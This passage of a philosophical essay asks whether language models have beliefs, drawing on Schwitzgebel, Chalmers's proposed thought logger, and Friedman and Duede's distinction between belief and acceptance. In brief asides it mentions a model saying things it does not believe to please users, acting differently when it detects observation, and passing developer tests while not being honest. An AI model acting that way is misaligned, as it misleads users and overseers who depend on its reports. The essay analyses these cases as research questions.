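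Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Something in an extravert's brain makes them outgoing, but being an extravert is just being outgoing, whatever the brain is like. He imagines two friends, Trina and Jordan, who both act, think and feel as though plaid dungarees are hideous, although their minds work differently underneath. If the word "belief" applied only to Trina, we would need a new word for what she and Jordan have in common. The new word would be more useful, because we could use it to predict that neither of them would want plaid dungarees for their birthday. Schwitzgebel suggests that "belief" already has the meaning we would give the new word.

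His account also counts conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised, among the tendencies that make up a belief. If the nursing robot in his example isn't conscious, it could be a borderline believer at most, and finding an internal model wouldn't change that.

The existence claim is therefore true on Fodor's account, if "model" means any suitable representation, and false on Dennett's and Schwitzgebel's. Experiments on robots can't show which account is right, because the accounts differ on how to describe the results. Chalmers thinks several notions are close to "belief" and that disputes over which one is really belief are at least partly verbal.

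### Asserting a belief before looking inside

The evidence claim matters more in practice, because the nurse has to decide what to say whichever account is right. In *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) criticises a study by Microsoft engineers that relied on GPT's behaviour to assess its intelligence, and argues for looking inside the model.

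One reason to distrust behaviour as evidence of belief is that a language model may be repeating what people write. A person usually says "I think the pills are in the drawer" because they think so, but a model may produce the same sentence for some other reason. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that the better these models become at mimicking human language, the more likely we are to see them as more human than they are.

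We constantly say what other people believe without examining their brains. We also say that a dog waiting by the door expects someone to come home. Chalmers notes that people can record human thoughts only piecemeal, based largely on behaviour. If claims about other people's beliefs were justified only where an internal model had been found, hardly any of them would be justified.

A defender of the claim can reply that human brains resemble one another, and that dogs don't learn to wait by the door by imitating descriptions of dogs. That's fair, but it only means that researchers should discount behaviour a model could have copied. Copying might explain why the robot says "I think", but it can't easily explain how the robot finds the pills after seeing a pharmacist move them, on a ward that no text describes.

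Block's machine gives the evidence claim little support. It shows that behaviour can't guarantee a mind, but evidence doesn't have to be a guarantee. The machine is also far too big to build. If a user has only two sensible choices for each word, then after 300 words the machine needs replies for 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A language model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Anyone who knows the model's size can therefore rule out that it stores a complete table of replies, without identifying anything inside the network.

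A mixture of memorised answers and shortcuts is a more realistic rival explanation. Millière and Buckner describe sceptics who think that language models succeed mostly on tasks similar to their training examples. But researchers can test this by observing how models behave on unfamiliar tasks, so they don't necessarily need to find an internal model before they talk of belief.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) reject the evidence claim outright. They start from everyday observations, such as ChatGPT answering a question about the capital of France. They argue that answering a question involves understanding it, and that both involve beliefs and intentions, so evidence that ChatGPT answers questions is also evidence that it has understanding, beliefs and intentions. They conclude that it is a complete cognitive agent. They answer the objection that ChatGPT is "just autocomplete"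 by saying that it can be autocomplete and other things too, as Michael Jordan is a basketball player but not just a basketball player. They also don't think strange mistakes show that ChatGPT has no mind, since children give irrelevant answers and make things up.

These replies are good, but the argument's starting point is too weak to support its conclusion. The one-line program that prints "Water is H2O" gives the right response to anyone who asks what water is. Whether a response is an answer, in the sense that requires understanding, depends on what else the system can do. Cappelen and Dever's case is therefore much stronger when it rests on a chatbot's handling of thousands of unfamiliar questions than when it rests on any single exchange. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with them that traditional philosophy of mind builds in assumptions about humans,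 but says that Cappelen and Dever leave some questions unexplored.

### Believing or only accepting

Friedman and Duede question whether the internal evidence that researchers now collect can identify a belief at all. They worry mainly that probes can't distinguish believing something from accepting it. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, they use "acceptance" for treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. For example, a couple who expect a new roof to cost $15,000 might plan their budget as if it will cost $20,000. They accept the higher figure for budgeting, but if a friend asks what they think the roof will cost, they say $15,000.

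A claim that someone accepts influences what they do, can come up in many subjects and has to be fairly consistent with other claims they accept. It can therefore meet much of Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards for belief. A probe that predicts whether a model treats a sentence as true may give the same reading whether the model believes the sentence or only accepts it.

According to Friedman and Duede, philosophers tell the two apart in two ways. Beliefs respond to evidence, and they stay the same from one context to another. Acceptances vary with what is practically at stake. Researchers can therefore change the evidence, the task or the stakes and watch what happens. For the nursing robot, the tests might look like this:

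| Change | If the robot believes the pills are in the drawer | If it only accepts this |
|---|---|---|
| It sees a pharmacist move the pills | It looks in the new place | It may keep going to the drawer if its instructions treat that as the default |
| It has to make an inventory of the ward | It lists the pills in that drawer | It may leave the drawer's contents blank |
| A mistake becomes much more costly | It may check first, but gives the same probability | It may stop treating the claim as true |

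The last test needs care because higher stakes can also change what a believer does without changing its credence. Program A would wait for more "open" readings if its programmer raised the threshold, but the same readings would still give the same credence. Researchers therefore have to measure the robot's credence as well as observe its behaviour.

The problem also comes up in experiments. Slocum and colleagues' ordinary probes couldn't distinguish prompted models from document-trained ones, but the prompted models may have accepted the false claims only for the length of the conversation. Sutradhar and Roger's internal measure did distinguish a prompted model from a trained one, so the limitation may not apply to every internal method. But Sutradhar and Roger knew what the difference might mean because they had trained one of the models and watched how both behaved.

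Friedman and Duede think that designing data to train a probe to distinguish what a model believes from what it only accepts would be a research project in itself. A researcher would need correctly labelled examples of both. Those labels would probably have to come from the model's behaviour in different situations.

They want researchers to start with behaviour and use it to decide what to look for inside. One of their examples is research on fish that sense their surroundings with weak electric fields. When two of these fish meet, each adjusts its field to avoid interfering with the other's. Biologists studied this response by applying signals across the whole fish. They realised only when they watched the fish hunting that prey produce narrower signals, and that the broad ones are mostly attempts at communication. Experiments with narrow signals then revealed a filtering mechanism that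 the earlier experiments would have missed.

For a language model, Friedman and Duede propose varying its training or standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools it can use and the conversation so far. They also recommend severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. They describe an experiment in which Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models for their opinions on issues such as a ban on single-use plastics, then checked whether the models chose single-use or reusable utensils. After the models debated the issue or read about it, both their stated opinions and their choices often changed.

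Friedman and Duede stress that this result is useful even if the models have no genuine beliefs, because it shows that a long conversation can change what a model does. Their method can therefore answer many practical questions without settling whether models have beliefs. It also has limits as a test for belief. Some philosophers think that beliefs themselves vary with context, so that someone may know a phone number when dialling it but not when asked for it. If a model treats a claim as true in one setting and not in another, it may have only accepted the claim, or it may have a belief that is active only in some settings. Observing more varied behaviour won't always show which. As Friedman and Duede acknowledge, a sophisticated model may also behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it.

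### What internal access could add

Goldstein and Levinstein are more hopeful about examining models' internals. They argue that we have much less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but perfect access to the models' internals. If beliefs are representations that play the right role, researchers should be able to find out whether models have beliefs as they learn more about what the models' representations do.

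They conclude that there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models have stable enough tendencies to act. Coding agents provide some of the best evidence that models do have such tendencies. An agent can break a job into parts, write the code, test it and change its plan when something fails, and it is natural to describe this in terms of what the agent believes about the code. But its goals come from the user's instructions, and it starts each session without memories of earlier ones.

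They consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs, because a small change to a question can produce a very different answer. They suggest two possible explanations. Each conversation may create a separate agent with its own beliefs and goals, such as winning at chess or writing poetry. Or the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it doesn't believe in order to achieve it. Both explanations can predict the same contradictory answers. Researchers could choose between them if they could see whether the model's representation of the fact changed along with its answers. Friedman and Duede's tests across settings might not be enough to distinguish the two.

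Someone with perfect access to a network's internals would still have to translate its numbers into beliefs. Chalmers proposes a programme for doing this, which he calls propositional interpretability. It aims to build a thought logger, which would take a full description of an AI system and list its beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself.

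The log has to contain whole propositions, since a list of active concepts wouldn't distinguish an order to kill people from an order not to. It also has to record the system's attitude to each proposition, because a system that believes a group of people is often denied loans is very different from one that has this as its goal.

The idea goes back to a problem the philosopher David Lewis set in 1974, which was to work out what a man called Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean, given all the physical facts about him. Donald Davidson had posed a similar problem a year earlier but allowed the interpreter to use only Karl's behaviour. Lewis admitted that his version wasn't realistic, since nobody has that much information about a person. Chalmers points out that researchers can come close to having that much about an AI system.

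Probes, sparse autoencoders and written reasoning can each supply only part of a log of a model's attitudes. A more promising method, by Feng and colleagues (2024), uses one probe to find people's names, another to find countries and a third to match them. It can then produce statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". Chalmers expects the full programme to take decades. Even then, no log could be complete, because anyone who believes one claim also believes, in a sense, infinitely many others of the form "either this claim or that one is true". He suggests logging only the attitudes that are active or most important.

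A thought logger with separate entries for believing and accepting could meet Friedman and Duede's objection. Chalmers already lists supposing something for the sake of argument as a separate attitude, and he is open to adding others. But to check the logger, researchers would again need cases in which they knew that a model accepted something without believing it.

### Why identifying a belief takes behaviour

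Reading a written program's code is nearly enough to identify what a variable represents, but there is no comparably direct way to identify what a state in a trained network represents. Chalmers explains that most theories of what mental states represent rely on the information a state carries, how the system uses the state, or both. To find out how a network uses a state, researchers usually edit the state and see what the network does differently, which is behavioural evidence.

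Cappelen and Dever argue that internal findings alone don't show what a network represents. Suppose researchers find the image that most strongly activates a neuron in a network that identifies animals. The image looks like a dog's snout, so they conclude that the network recognises dogs partly by their snouts. But the image is only a pattern of pixels, and the researchers supplied the label "snout". Similarly, if a group of your neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, this wouldn't show that you were thinking about Argentina. Cappelen and Dever allow that researchers could combine internal findings with further arguments to reach conclusions about content. The Othello experiments go some way towards this, because editing the supposed board changed the network's moves in line with the rules of the game. However, this evidence also relies on behaviour,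 since the moves are behaviour.

An interpretation of a system's internal states has to connect at some point with the system's inputs and outputs, even if researchers trace only how those states affect one another. For the nursing robot, they could change the state that supposedly represents the pills' location and check whether the planned route changes too. But they would first have to know which state represents the planned route, and the obvious way to find out is to see where the robot goes. Chalmers accepts this requirement, since the facts he would give an interpreter include a network's inputs and outputs as well as its weights and activations.

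Researchers need behaviour to find an internal model, so behaviour has value as evidence even before a model is found. This doesn't refute the evidence claim, because someone could still hold that behaviour is necessary for identifying a belief but never sufficient to justify asserting one. They would have to explain why no amount of varied behaviour is enough for a machine when it is enough for people. The theorems about extracting a world model from an agent's choices also count against this view, because they can justify conclusions about what information guides an agent without locating that information inside it.

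The evidence claim is more plausible for some beliefs than for others. If the nursing robot keeps finding pills wherever someone has moved them, the nurse has good grounds for saying that it believes they are there, at least on a dispositional account. It is harder to tell from behaviour whether a model believes what it tells its developers, because an honest model and an evaluation simulator may give the same answers in every test that the developers can mark. If they do, nobody should assert that the model believes its answers until evidence from its internals or its training favours honesty.

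### Belief talk as a convenience

Some philosophers, whom Millière and Buckner call fictionalists, think that language models have no beliefs but that it is useful to pretend they do. An exchange in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Jessica, 2026) shows why researchers find the word "beliefs" hard to avoid. When an audience member objects to it in a talk on how language models make medical decisions, the speaker replies that the models' reported beliefs help to work out what scoring rule their decisions imply, and adds that it isn't clear exactly what people's beliefs are either.

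The convenience claim is less sceptical than fictionalism because it applies only until someone identifies an internal model, but this limit makes it hard to defend. If engineers find a model of the ward inside the nursing robot next year, they will have learned that what the nurse said this year was already true, since the discovery won't have given the robot its belief. The nurse's statement was a hypothesis, and a hypothesis can be true or false before anyone can check it. Anyone who thinks the statement was a fiction before the discovery needs a reason to change their mind afterwards.

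Cappelen and Dever argue that talk about what chatbots understand is neither loose talk nor pretence. One objection is that loose talk normally has a more precise version. Someone who says it is three o'clock can, if it matters, say it is two minutes past. The nurse has no such version to give. The engineer could give the probability that the network assigns to a particular command, but that describes the robot's response to one input, whereas the nurse's statement also predicts what it will do in many other situations. They also object that people can stop pretending when they choose, whereas we can't easily stop hearing a chatbot's replies as answers.

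Researchers who want to avoid the assumptions that come with "belief" can define a new term. Schwitzgebel suggests "belief*", which describes behaviour and makes no claim about consciousness. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked and usually gives answers that fit with this to other questions where it is relevant. Chalmers's "generalized" attitudes are broader still. He would say that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70, without implying that it has a mind. Statements in these terms are literally true or false, and researchers can test many of them now.

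Schwitzgebel expects that people will often forget the asterisk and say "believes" when they mean "believes*". A nurse who hears that the robot believes the pills are in the drawer may assume that it would feel surprised to find the drawer empty, though "belief*" doesn't imply any such feeling.
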